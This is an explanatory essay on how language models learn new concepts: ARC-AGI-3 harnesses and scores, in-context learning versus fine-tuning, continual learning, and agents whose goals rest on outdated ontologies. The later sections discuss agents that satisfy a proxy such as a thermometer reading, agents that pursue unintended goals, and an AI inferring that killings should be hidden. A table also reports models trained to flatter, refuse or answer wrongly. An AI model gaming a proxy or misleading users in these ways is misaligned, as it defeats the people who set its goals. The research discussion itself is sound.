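Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of the ten completed every level. It published 25 of the games as a demonstration. Official scores for commercial models come from 55 semi-private games, which are harder and have mostly different mechanics. Another 55 are reserved for a competition.

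### Scoring by efficiency

A model can eventually stumble on a solution by trying everything, so the score depends on how many moves it needs. If a typical successful first-time player completes a level in *h* moves and the model takes *a*, the score for the level is

S = (h / a)²

A model that takes twice as many moves as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Only moves in the game count, so thinking longer before a move does not lower the score. A model gets a small bonus for using fewer moves than the person, but a cap on each game stops the bonus from making up for unfinished levels.

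Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, for a total of 15. A model that completes the first three levels in as many moves as a human and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15 = 40%. If it needed twice as many moves, it would score 10%. A score of 10% can therefore mean that a model learned much of a game but explored it inefficiently.

The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that each game was solved by some people, not that the average person scores 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

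### The rise from 0.50% to 62.7%

The best model scored 0.37% when the test appeared in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The foundation revised the paper in April with a less demanding human baseline, and the best launch score rose to 0.50%. The table shows later scores under ARC Prize's standard conditions. The scores for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and the last two come from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

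| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March, as rescored) | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% |

Astra also scored 99.9% in a second set-up, which lets a model use the memory features its provider built. The newest coverage, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026), gives the same two figures. In the second set-up, at maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. ARC Prize now finds that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works. It had expected models to need far more exploration than people even after they learned to finish the games.

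TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although those scores come from different set-ups. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, still an eightfold rise.

### What the harness keeps

A *harness* is the software that controls what a model sees during a test, what notes it keeps and how it acts. The harness matters a great deal for a frozen model, because anything the model has learned about the game has to be in the material the harness supplies at each turn.

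OpenAI examined ARC Prize's standard harness in July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol had done poorly. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and brief notes. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell about 42 grids fit within that limit, while a game can run to hundreds of frames.

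OpenAI then ran the public games with two general settings from its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other summarises old parts of a conversation instead of deleting them as the standard harness does. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. The weights were the same in both runs, so a large part of the model's apparent inability to learn came from losing earlier reasoning and conversation.

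ARC Prize has since tested Astra under both conditions. The table shows its scores on the semi-private games at each level of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's own context management |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Extra reasoning made almost no difference with the provider's context management, but in the standard harness, maximum effort scored 45 percentage points higher than low effort. Astra may have spent much of that effort rediscovering things it had worked out earlier and lost. Oddly, no reasoning beat low reasoning in the standard harness. Perhaps a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps, but ARC Prize does not report a test of this.

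The standard harness lets a model carry notes forward, and Astra's were dense. In a game with extendable parts, it wrote the plan `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`, where 8 and 10 are colours that identify mechanisms. In another game, it recorded `Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west`. With notes like these and a limited view of the past, it still beat OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester, although that estimate is for the easier public games. A frozen model can therefore learn a good deal through notes it writes for itself.

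The remaining gap of 37 points suggests how much such notes leave out. A player that is still exploring doesn't know which details will matter, and one it doesn't write down may be gone a few dozen moves later. ARC Prize treats the choice of what to keep as part of the skill under test, and argues that a future general intelligence should manage with the standard harness. Human testers, however, could remember their earlier thoughts from move to move, so the higher score seems a fairer measure of whether a model can learn a game at all. But outsiders can't read the reasoning that the provider's system preserves, so they can't tell whether Astra stored general rules or a long record of particular episodes.

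### Harnesses that contain the answer

Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build other harnesses around a few public games, then tested those harnesses on games the researchers had not seen. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but stayed at 0% on another. The foundation concludes that the harness's builders had supplied the strategy.

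The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet considers general settings acceptable if they are available to every customer, but not software made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format.

*Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, from the software project Strands Agents, reports that Claude Opus 5 reached that score with the project's general-purpose harness. The official score is 30.16%. The higher result is hard to count as evidence for or against learning in context, because nobody appears to have verified it. It presumably comes from the public games, since outsiders have no general access to the others, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

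### Reading the rules and finding them by acting

A model that is given the rules in a document does not have to work them out. The SkyNet manual, for example, states which call is required. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the model has to work out the rule itself, so success there is stronger evidence that it can form a new composite concept without being told the definition.

However, a player can test a guess with one move and drop it if the grid does not change as expected, whereas a model that misreads a clause in a CL-bench document gets no feedback on the mistake before it is graded. In a further ARC Prize experiment, Astra could also run code. For the maze game, it first wrote a program to find paths, then added a second for combat and a third to predict the patrols, and used a fourth to check its predictions against what it observed.

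This may be one reason why Astra can approach 100% on the games while no published score on CL-bench is much above a quarter. It probably matters more that most published CL-bench scores are for older models and that a model fails a whole task if it misses a single criterion. Models from around the time CL-bench was published solved about a fifth of its tasks and scored below 1% on the games.

Those early failures may have had causes other than an inability to discover rules. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five of the public games, replacing the grids with short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.40% on the official games, cleared every level of all five. The paper cautions that the rewritten games could not reproduce the spatial puzzles exactly. Short strings also take up far less of the context than grids, which eases the memory problem. But the result suggests that a model that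 fails on the grids may still be able to infer roughly similar rules from text.

### New concepts or new combinations

The design of the games limits how new their concepts can be. The foundation restricts them to what psychologists call core knowledge, the basic ideas that people have without special education. A player needs to recognise objects that persist and collide, shapes and symmetries, simple physics such as gravity, and the fact that some things pursue goals. The designers also intend difficulty to come from combining mechanics. *Schema* (2026), a paper on software that learns such games by writing programs, likewise describes successive levels as recombining them.

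A rule such as "guards move one step towards you whenever you pick something up" would be new to a player, but every word in it is familiar. By the earlier distinction, it is a new composite concept, not a new primitive one. The foundation wrote the game engine in Python, so each game's rules can also be stated in a programming language that every leading model can use. A model might fail to find the right program, but no game requires a concept that the model could not already express.

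The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 translated tasks into algebra and formulated equations for reflections, which ARC Prize had not seen a model do before. The standard equation for reflecting a point in a vertical mirror at position *c* replaces the point's horizontal position *x* with 2*c* − *x*. The equation is old, but the model had to discover that it described the coloured cells in front of it.

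The games are better than most of the language experiments for some of the four tests for having a concept. Later levels use a mechanic in a new layout, which tests whether the model can apply it to new instances, and add other mechanics, which tests whether the model can combine it with them. The games are of little use for the conflict test, because their designers removed the symbols and conventions that could have carried an older meaning.

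### Whether training on similar games explains the rise

Contamination could still explain the success. Models are unlikely to have copied answers to the semi-private games, but a developer can generate thousands of similar games and train a model on them. The foundation believes something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, which used static puzzles. In one check, Gemini 3 referred to the puzzles' colours by the correct names, although the prompt contained only numbers and didn't explain which number stood for which colour.

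A model trained on tasks similar to those in the test could score highly just by recognising mechanics it already knows. Spiesberger and colleagues' experiment with MuSR shows that gains from training can spread even to items outside the training data.

The foundation's rule for keeping games distinct still allows games that share most of their mechanics. Under the rule, two games are too similar if one program can solve both and is at most half the combined length of two separate programs. But if the separate programs are already as short as possible, a joint program can never save more than half, and it saves exactly half only if the two games have the same solution. The rule therefore excludes only near-duplicates. The designers' deliberate choice to give the private games mechanics that overlap little with the public ones is better protection.

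Opus 5 scored much higher than Opus 4.8 on ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the benchmark's format became public and has not explained the gain. Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, his private set of puzzle games, where the gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre.

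Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad game could be an isolated setback, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had also made broader gains on Witness, though much smaller ones. These results most naturally suggest that the model improved at learning games in general, and improved more at games like those in ARC-AGI-3. We don't know how much of Astra's further rise has the same cause, because there are no comparable Witness results for Astra.

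Liew (2026) goes further in *Explore Before You Solve*, claiming that trivial strategies, such as a single blind move or one key pressed repeatedly, are enough for all 25 public games. If this means getting past the opening level, it agrees with what the designers say about opening levels. If it means completing whole games, it is hard to reconcile with the designers' automated checks, which required that up to a million random moves should not beat a later level. It would also be hard to explain why models had completed only six of the public games by the end of July. Either way, Liew's analysis does not cover the semi-private games used for the official scores.

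New games from a different team, in an unpublished format, would better test whether Astra's success comes from practice on similar games. If Astra learned them as efficiently as the ARC-AGI-3 games, such practice could not account for much of its success. The new games would also have to be less predictable. ARC Prize notes that in ARC-AGI-3 the same move in the same situation always has the same effect and every game has a fixed goal, which is rarely true of the situations in which people form new concepts.

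## Learning from context compared with changing the weights or adding a memory

Almost every failure described so far comes from a model with fixed weights. The fixed weights explain these failures only if the same model would have learned the same material better by training on it. Context already acts on a layer like a temporary change to its weights, but a lasting change chosen by training might do more. Researchers have compared learning from context with training, using facts, rules, a grammar book and single words.

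### The same facts in context and in training

*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on a small body of new text. What the model learns this way can be surprisingly narrow. For example, models fine-tuned on statements like "B's mother is A" fail to answer "Who is A's son?", which is known as the reversal curse. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same facts either as training data or as text in its context.

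Most of the facts used invented words. One set had a hundred comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the model had to judge whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. Another had premises such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", from which the model had to conclude that all troff are yomp. The largest set described 110 categories of animals and objects, modelled on real ones but with invented nouns, verbs and adjectives.

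Context gave better results than fine-tuning overall. The advantage was greatest for an older set of one-sentence descriptions of fictional celebrities. When the training text always put the name before the description, the fine-tuned model almost never picked the right name for a description, but the model with the descriptions in its context was right nearly every time. The advantage was smaller for the invented comparisons and moderate for the 110 categories.

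The test closest to acquiring a concept was hard whether the model had the text in context or was fine-tuned on it. For some categories, the text stated only which larger category they belonged to, and the model had to infer the rest, as a reader told that a grud is a mammal can infer that it is warm-blooded. Context did only minimally better than fine-tuning. However, the model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, dates from 2024, and it could not reason in writing first because the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to each answer.

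Lampinen and colleagues then had a model read the training text in context and write rephrasings, reversals and other inferences. When they added these to the training data, the fine-tuned model improved and often did better than a model given the text in context. Weights can therefore hold new knowledge in a form the model can use flexibly, but in this experiment a model first had to draw the inferences from context.

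### Facts that a model can recite but not use

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, trained small open models on invented facts, most of which conflict with common knowledge. For example, a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. The researchers then asked the models questions such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

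Each answer received two grades. The strict grade required the right conclusion, that the cold would melt the vessel. The lenient grade also accepted an answer that only repeated the fact about Zorvathine. The difference between the two grades measures how often a model recited the fact without using it.

This difference was 26–28 percentage points when the training data repeated each fact in two fixed formats, but only 3–4 points with 24 varied examples per fact. Training on the repeated statements for eight times as many steps did not consistently improve performance on questions that required using the fact. Training on varied rewordings and recall questions helped a lot, even when the data included no worked applications.

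The researchers also trained a model with 4 billion weights on twenty facts in sequence. Afterward, it correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts if the training had used repeated statements, and 46% if it had used varied examples. Most of this difference came from how the researchers had taught the *later* facts. The model still gave statements of the earlier facts a higher probability than before training, so it had not fully lost them. But when it failed on a fact taught by repetition, its answer usually contained material from a later fact. This resembles an inert representation, since the information remains in the model but does not produce the answer.

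Putting the facts back in the prompt largely solved the problem. On questions that required applying a fact or combining it with other knowledge, the model trained on varied examples scored about 46% from its weights alone and 77% with the relevant fact in its context. The training had also lowered the model's score on unrelated questions from 81% to 62%. O'Neill and colleagues note that they did not control the size of the weight changes, so varied examples may have helped partly by changing the weights less.

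*Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (Saka, 2026) reports a similar pattern. Models trained to predict the text of new facts recalled 30% of them in conversation, compared with 80% when the facts were in context. Their scores on a school mathematics test also fell by 36–38 points. A second method worked much better. Saka put a rule about sets of three whole numbers in a model's context, recorded its judgements, and trained it to reproduce them without the rule. After this training, the two models tested scored 83% and 88% without the rule, compared with 84% and 88% with it in context, and their mathematics scores did not change.

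*Context distillation* trains a model to behave without a text as it does with the text in context. The model with the text is the teacher, and the model without it is the student. Two of the methods researchers have tried on the Kalamang translation test work this way. One keeps the model's weights frozen, and the other changes them.

### Cartridges and a compact store for a book

The key-value cache for a text of 128,000 tokens takes up 84 gigabytes in a version of Meta's Llama with 70 billion weights. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) replaces this cache with a cartridge, a much smaller store made by training.

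1. Software cuts the document into pieces of 512 to 4,096 tokens.
2. The model reads a piece and writes a question about it, then a second copy of the model answers. General instructions, such as to summarise or to think of uses, keep the questions varied.
3. The researchers create a short list of keys and values, starting with those for the opening of the document.
4. Training adjusts this list, and nothing else, until the model predicts the conversations from the list as it would from the text.

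For a conversation x about a piece of text c, training minimises

Σᵢ KL( P(· | c, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ‖ P_Z(· | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

P is the frozen model's next-token distribution with the text in context, and P_Z is its next-token distribution with the cartridge Z in place of the text. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they match.

A cartridge trained only to predict the document memorised it perfectly in less than a hundredth of the usual memory. But the model then did badly on other kinds of question, so repetition had again left it able to recite the text but make little use of it.

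For Kalamang, the researchers used a Llama model with 8 billion weights and a context window of 128,000 tokens. The full grammar book, which has 484,000 tokens in their version, does not fit. A cartridge made from the whole book scored 11 points of chrF higher than a prompt with about the first 130,000 tokens. That comparison favours the cartridge, since the prompt left out most of the book. The cartridge only tied with a prompt containing a hand-picked selection of 60,000 tokens.

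Eyuboglu and colleagues also stored the book in small trainable additions to the weights, a method called LoRA. With the same amount of memory, the cartridge scored 4.5 points higher than LoRA on Kalamang translation. Enlarging the LoRA additions lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 54.7% to 45.3%, while enlarging the cartridge barely changed it.

A cartridge is a set of freely chosen vectors in every layer, which is the more powerful kind of prefix in Petrov and colleagues' analysis of prompting. Their limit on what a prefix can change in a single attention layer therefore also applies to cartridges. The cartridge lets the model use the book with fewer computing resources, but these results don't suggest that it teaches the model anything about Kalamang that a well-chosen prompt could not.

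### SIEVE and rules trained into the weights

*SIEVE* (Asawa, Dimakis and Zaharia, 2026) uses context distillation to change the model's weights. The method needs only the teaching material and three sample questions.

1. A model splits the material into separate units, such as single rules.
2. It picks a few units that belong together and writes a new question that they apply to, following the format of the samples.
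3. It checks every unit and keeps only those that the question needs. (The researchers skipped this step for Kalamang.)
4. It answers the question with just those units in its context.
5. Training adjusts the weights until the model gives the same answer without any of the units.

Much of the difficulty in translating Zhuang was finding the right rule. SIEVE selects the relevant rules before training starts, which seems to help. In one test, a model had to price shopping carts under 30 discount rules, such as 10% off for students who spend at least $50. Its accuracy was 30% after training on answers produced with all 30 rules in context, and 36% when those answers were produced with only the relevant rules.

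Asawa and colleagues report that on this test, the trained model did 37.7% better, in relative terms, than the original model with all the rules in its prompt. This is the best evidence here that changing the weights can improve on learning from context. But the researchers had switched off the model's written reasoning, which would probably have helped it pick out the relevant rules from the prompt.

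When translating Kalamang into English, the model scored 15.9 chrF with no material, 19.1 with a cartridge and 24.5 after SIEVE. The comparison with prompting is unclear, because the paper says in one place that SIEVE matches prompting and in another that both methods fall short of it. The researchers also had to extend the model's normal context window to fit the prompt.

Context distillation also depends on how well the model can use the material in context. A Llama model priced only 4.5% of the carts correctly with the rules in its prompt, and 3.4% after training. A student that learns from its own answers needs a teacher that can already use the text, so the method is better suited to storing what a model can learn from context than to teaching it material it can't learn that way.

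### Training the vector for one new word

*Neologism learning* changes even less of the model. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma 3, a small open model with 4 billion weights, and trained only that word's embedding. Each training question ended "Give me a ~word answer" and was paired with an answer of the intended kind and an ordinary answer to avoid.

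For comparison, they explained an invented word to the model with ten examples in the prompt. The table shows how far each method moved the model from its usual answers toward the training examples, as a percentage of the full distance. For instance, the model normally wrote about 43 sentences and the single-sentence examples averaged 1.2, so an answer of 22 sentences would score about 50%. Scores above 100% mean the model went further than the examples.

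| Meaning of the word | Gemma, examples in context | Gemma, trained embedding | Gemini 2.5 Pro, examples in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in a single sentence | 71% | 98% | 90% |
| Use "like" very often | 13% | 103% | 83% |
| Flatter the user | 30% | 103% | 107% |
| Refuse to answer | 67% | 95% | 109% |
| Give a wrong answer | 49% | 103% | 40% |

Training worked far better for Gemma than learning from context, but it used 2,100 examples instead of ten. A stronger model learned most of the words quite well from ten examples, which suggests that much of Gemma's difficulty came from its size.

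All five meanings are familiar, so each word is only a new label or a new combination. The model could also help to define the words. The researchers asked it questions about each one and had a second model summarise the replies as an instruction. Across seven words, these instructions covered 83% of the distance on average, compared with 92% for the trained embeddings. Instructions in ordinary English could therefore have given the model most of what the trained embeddings did.

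Training had a clearer advantage with a harder concept. Hewitt and colleagues trained a word to stand for answers to which a Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. This criterion is hard to turn into instructions for a writer. With five examples in context, 28% of the answers met it, compared with 67% with the trained word, though the amounts of material again differed. The rest of the network was frozen, so it could already produce such answers when given the right input. The examples may have worked less well because no short prompt conveyed the concept, rather than because the frozen weights could not express it.

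### Memory across a series of tasks

*Continual Learning Bench* tests whether AI systems improve by building up an understanding of their work, as a person does over weeks in a new job. Snorkel AI and two universities presented it at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference. Each of its six tasks is a series of problems with a shared structure that the system has to discover.

In one task, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database. Its names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The system may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the system has learned becomes false. The system is then like a learner who has to revise a concept.

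A strong model might score well without learning anything, so the researchers also run each system with no record of earlier problems. They define its gain as

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, has a gain of 0.15 / 0.60 = 25%.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest gain of any system, 25.4%, with the simplest approach, which was to keep its whole history in context. The same model gained 18.2% when it kept structured notes instead. ACE, a system that updates a written playbook after each problem, gained 8.6% and was the most expensive, at about $63 for a full run. As in ARC-AGI-3, the notes may have left out details that mattered later.

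Full context's gain of 25% still left three quarters of the possible improvement unachieved. Snorkel AI's researchers and their co-authors found that models often held on to early, incorrect beliefs even when feedback contradicted them, and that models relied too heavily on the most recent problems. Keeping all the evidence in context did not ensure that a model revised its beliefs.

The memory systems in this comparison stored text or selected it from a record, without changing the weights. The results therefore favour full context over notes and retrieval, but do not show whether it works better than weight updates. The models also date from the first half of 2026 or earlier.

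### The cost of reading again

When a concept exists only as text in the context, the model has to work out again what the text implies in every run, because its weights have not changed. Software can save the keys and values computed from a document to avoid reprocessing it, but they still take up memory, and the model uses them for every token it writes. In Eyuboglu and colleagues' measurements, lengthening the context from 1,000 to 120,000 tokens cut the number of tokens one processor could produce per second by a factor of 77.

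Training has a high initial cost but makes each later use cheaper. If it costs T, and answering a question costs c with the full text and d with the trained version, training pays for itself after

n = T / (c − d)

questions. A cartridge as good as the full text took about half an hour on eight large processors. This is worthwhile for a manual that thousands of people consult, but not for a document that someone reads once.

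Rebuilding a concept from context may also affect how well a model can use it. In the hidden-map experiments, the map became clear only in the later layers, which left few layers in which to use it. A trained embedding is available from the first layer onwards, which might be one reason it works well, although Hewitt and colleagues did not test this.

### Whether long contexts can replace weight updates

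People who disagree about *continual learning*, the ability to keep improving with experience, often have different limits in mind. Some are concerned with how much text a model can hold and reread in practice, and others with whether there are things a frozen model cannot learn from any amount of text.

O'Neill and Partridge, in *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era*, describe a practical limit on learning from context. They call current models "amnesiacs" because a model whose context is full has to start again with only a summary. The store of keys and values grows with every token and soon takes up more memory than the weights. They conclude that systems that learn continuously must move information from text into weights, but they think this is practical only for specialised models, because the resources needed rise with the range of things to remember. Both work for Baseten,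 which has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells services for running AI models.

The memory needed to keep a text in context is a real problem, but cartridges can reduce it without changing the model's weights. On average across Eyuboglu and colleagues' tests, cartridges matched the performance of having the full text in context while using about one thirty-ninth of the memory. O'Neill's own later study of invented facts also shows that repeated weight updates can easily make earlier knowledge unusable.

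In the discussion of his post *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that Bayesian inference can do no better than its set of hypotheses allows, and that in the cases he has in mind the truth is "WAY outside the hypothesis space, regardless of context size". Hypotheses outside that space have a prior of zero, which no amount of evidence can raise. Byrnes leaves open whether a system that repeatedly gathers data and retrains a model could learn continually. If one did, he would credit the training program rather than what the model had learned by imitating text.

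Supporters of long contexts can accept that some such concepts exist, because they only need to show that most useful learning recombines ideas a model already has. The evidence for that is fairly good. In several of these experiments, models used facts better when the facts were in the context than when they were in the weights, and full context did best on Continual Learning Bench. But nobody has shown that any concept tested was outside what the model could already express, so these successes do not refute Byrnes.

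Combining learning from context with changes to the weights may prove more useful than either alone. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) describes a method that uses a model with a demonstration in its context to train a copy without one. The copy writes its own attempts, and training moves its predictions towards those of the model with the demonstration. Repeating this could make what the model learned from context in one round part of its starting point for the next. None of the experiments here tests whether repeated rounds would let a model learn a concept it could not have learned from a single context.

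## Goals stated in a concept that later needs revision

In the experiments so far, a model that failed to revise a concept gave a wrong answer. The consequences can be worse when the concept is part of a goal. A language-model agent, which uses software tools to carry out a task, may learn partway through that a word in its instructions is based on a mistaken or oversimplified view of the world. It then has to decide what the instructions now require, which may be unclear even if it knows all the facts.

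### A corridor with an extra cell

A designer can state an agent's goal as a *utility function*, which gives every state of the world a number for how desirable it is. The function is defined only over states in the agent's ontology, so if the agent later adopts a better ontology, the function may not assign a value to anything in it. Peter de Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis* in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011).

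One of his examples is an agent that knows only classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility function depends on temperature, and therefore on the movement of atoms. In quantum physics atoms are not clearly defined objects, and the agent's new ontology may not include them.

A designer could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which remain available whatever theory the agent adopts. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the world, not the readings. An agent that only has to make a thermometer show 20 °C can warm the thermometer and leave the room cold.

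He proposes translating the goal instead. A map φ links each state s in the new ontology to the old states it most resembles, with a probability for each. The new state is then worth the average value of those old states:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(r | s) · U_old(r), summed over the old states r

His test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells.

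De Blanc finds φ by comparing how the two corridors behave, without using the names of the cells. He also needs a second map ψ from old states to new ones. Let Tˣ be the table of probabilities for where action x leads, and A the table of what the agent sees in each state, with subscript 0 for the old corridor and 1 for the new. A program searches for the maps that minimise

Σₓ [ KL(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + KL(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) ] + KL(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + KL(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

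KL measures the difference between distributions and is also used in cartridge training. The first term is small if the agent can translate a new cell into an old one, predict the result of a step there, and get the right answer after translating back. The last two terms require matching cells to look alike.

The table shows the best map from ten runs, with probabilities rounded. The third column gives the values for de Blanc's goal. The last column applies his map to a different goal, which is to stand in the second cell of the old corridor.

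| New cell | Matching old cells | Value if the goal was old cell 4 | Value if the goal was old cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, 50% each | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For de Blanc's goal, the obvious answer is to stand at the new right-hand end. With the other goal, the middle cell gets half the full value. That figure depends only on the layout of the corridor, not on why anyone wanted the agent in the second cell. If the reason was a light switch on the wall there, the middle cell may be worth nothing.

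De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large ontologies. It also needs both ontologies as complete tables of states and actions, which nobody can write down for a language model.

### Diamonds without fundamental carbon

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes an agent whose goal seems precisely defined. The agent has to make as much diamond as possible, measured by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose its programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei, and allow the agent to consider only universes made of indivisible atoms. The agent represents carbon as the number 6, so its utility function counts objects of type 6 bonded to four others of type 6.

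The agent then sees the results of experiments in nuclear physics. It can't adopt nuclear theory, because none of its hypotheses describes a universe that runs on nuclear physics. The simplest explanation left is that an enormous computer, itself made of indivisible atoms, is simulating nuclear physics and feeding the results to the agent's camera. The agent then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside that computer. Its actions would be hard to predict, but it would have no interest in the diamonds its programmers wanted.

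Arbital adds that an agent that considers nuclear universes impossible behaves exactly like one that believes in them but doesn't care what happens there. The formula for expected utility shows why. An agent rates an action a by

Σ P(h) · U(a, h), summed over its hypotheses h

A hypothesis h doesn't affect an agent's choice between actions if P(h) is zero or if U(a, h) is the same for every action a. Observers who see only the agent's behaviour therefore can't tell whether it lacks the concept needed to form the hypothesis or doesn't care whether the hypothesis is true.

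Most people would expect a sensible agent to conclude that carbon atoms are really nuclei with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and to keep making diamonds. The encyclopedia calls this step *utility rebinding* and reports that nobody has a formula for it. The agent must also decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, a question that could not come up while it treated carbon as indivisible. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but it has two extra neutrons and is heavier.

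The agent could ask its programmers, but its goal would then depend on the concept of a programmer. If that concept also refers to fundamental carbon atoms, the agent may no longer be able to find any programmers in its new picture of the world.

### When the user and the AI have different ontologies

John Wentworth, in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), describes a similar problem between two parties. People mostly care about things they infer and cannot observe directly, such as whether a stranger is happy. Statisticians call these *latent variables*. They belong to a person's model of the world, and some may correspond to nothing outside it. A person who values the happiness of ghosts wants ghosts to be happy, and does not merely want to believe that they are. An AI with a better model of the world would have no ghosts in that model, so it could not improve their happiness.

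An AI that tries to help may therefore make wrong predictions if it uses the person's model, but if it uses its own, the things the person cares about may be undefined. Letting the person judge outcomes does not solve the problem. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks worlds with mass graves in the news low but fails to notice mass killings that the pictures leave out, so the AI concludes that people want such killings kept quiet.

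A reviewer of Wentworth's essay notes that its problem resembles de Blanc's, except that the translation is from the user's ontology to the AI's instead of from an old ontology to a new one. The reviewer proposes keeping the user's ontology as a loose template and considering only detailed models that map onto it. Each detailed state then has the value of the template state it maps to. De Blanc's approach also uses a map between ontologies, but here each hypothesis comes with its own map, so the agent doesn't have to find one after a crisis. The template has to be loose enough to fit whatever the world turns out to be like.

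The problem matters for language-model agents because users write instructions in their own terms. A frozen model may represent medicine, law or ecology in more detail than the user does, so a phrase that covers one thing for the user may cover several for the model.

### Whether an old goal has a correct translation

In many cases, the translation from the old concept to the new one seems obvious. For example, physics students still recognise chairs after a course on quantum mechanics. Wentworth argues that "tree" refers to a pattern that even an alien with a very different model of the world could recognise, because examining one tree tells you something about others.

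A commenter on the diamond problem suspects that the difficulty comes mostly from the example, because nobody would build a real agent by assigning the number 6 to carbon. An agent that has learned what "programmer" means from experience could use the same learning process to work out what the word refers to under a new theory, and its beliefs about the word would probably change along with its beliefs about physics. This reply fits language models well, because they learn words like "carbon" from millions of sentences, including sentences about nuclei and isotopes.

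Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes that, by default, when something people value turns out to consist of something else, they should value the second thing as they valued the first. Suppose people cared about warmth for its own sake, and then learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could conclude that warmth doesn't exist and stop caring about it. Or they could accept that warm things are still warm, and that warmth is this motion. The entry recommends the second response but notes that logic doesn't require it. Both responses are consistent, so a confused person can't choose between them just by trying to be consistent.

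Other cases call for more than a default. People who valued "heat" in both fireplaces and chilli peppers, and then learn how different the two are, have to decide whether one, both or neither still matters. The entry on diamonds compares carbon-14 to chimpanzees, which have some of the parts of a human mind. A society that valued whole human minds, and then learned that minds have parts, has to decide how much to value such a creature. Redefining "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities answers that question, even if whoever does it only meant to tidy up the definition.

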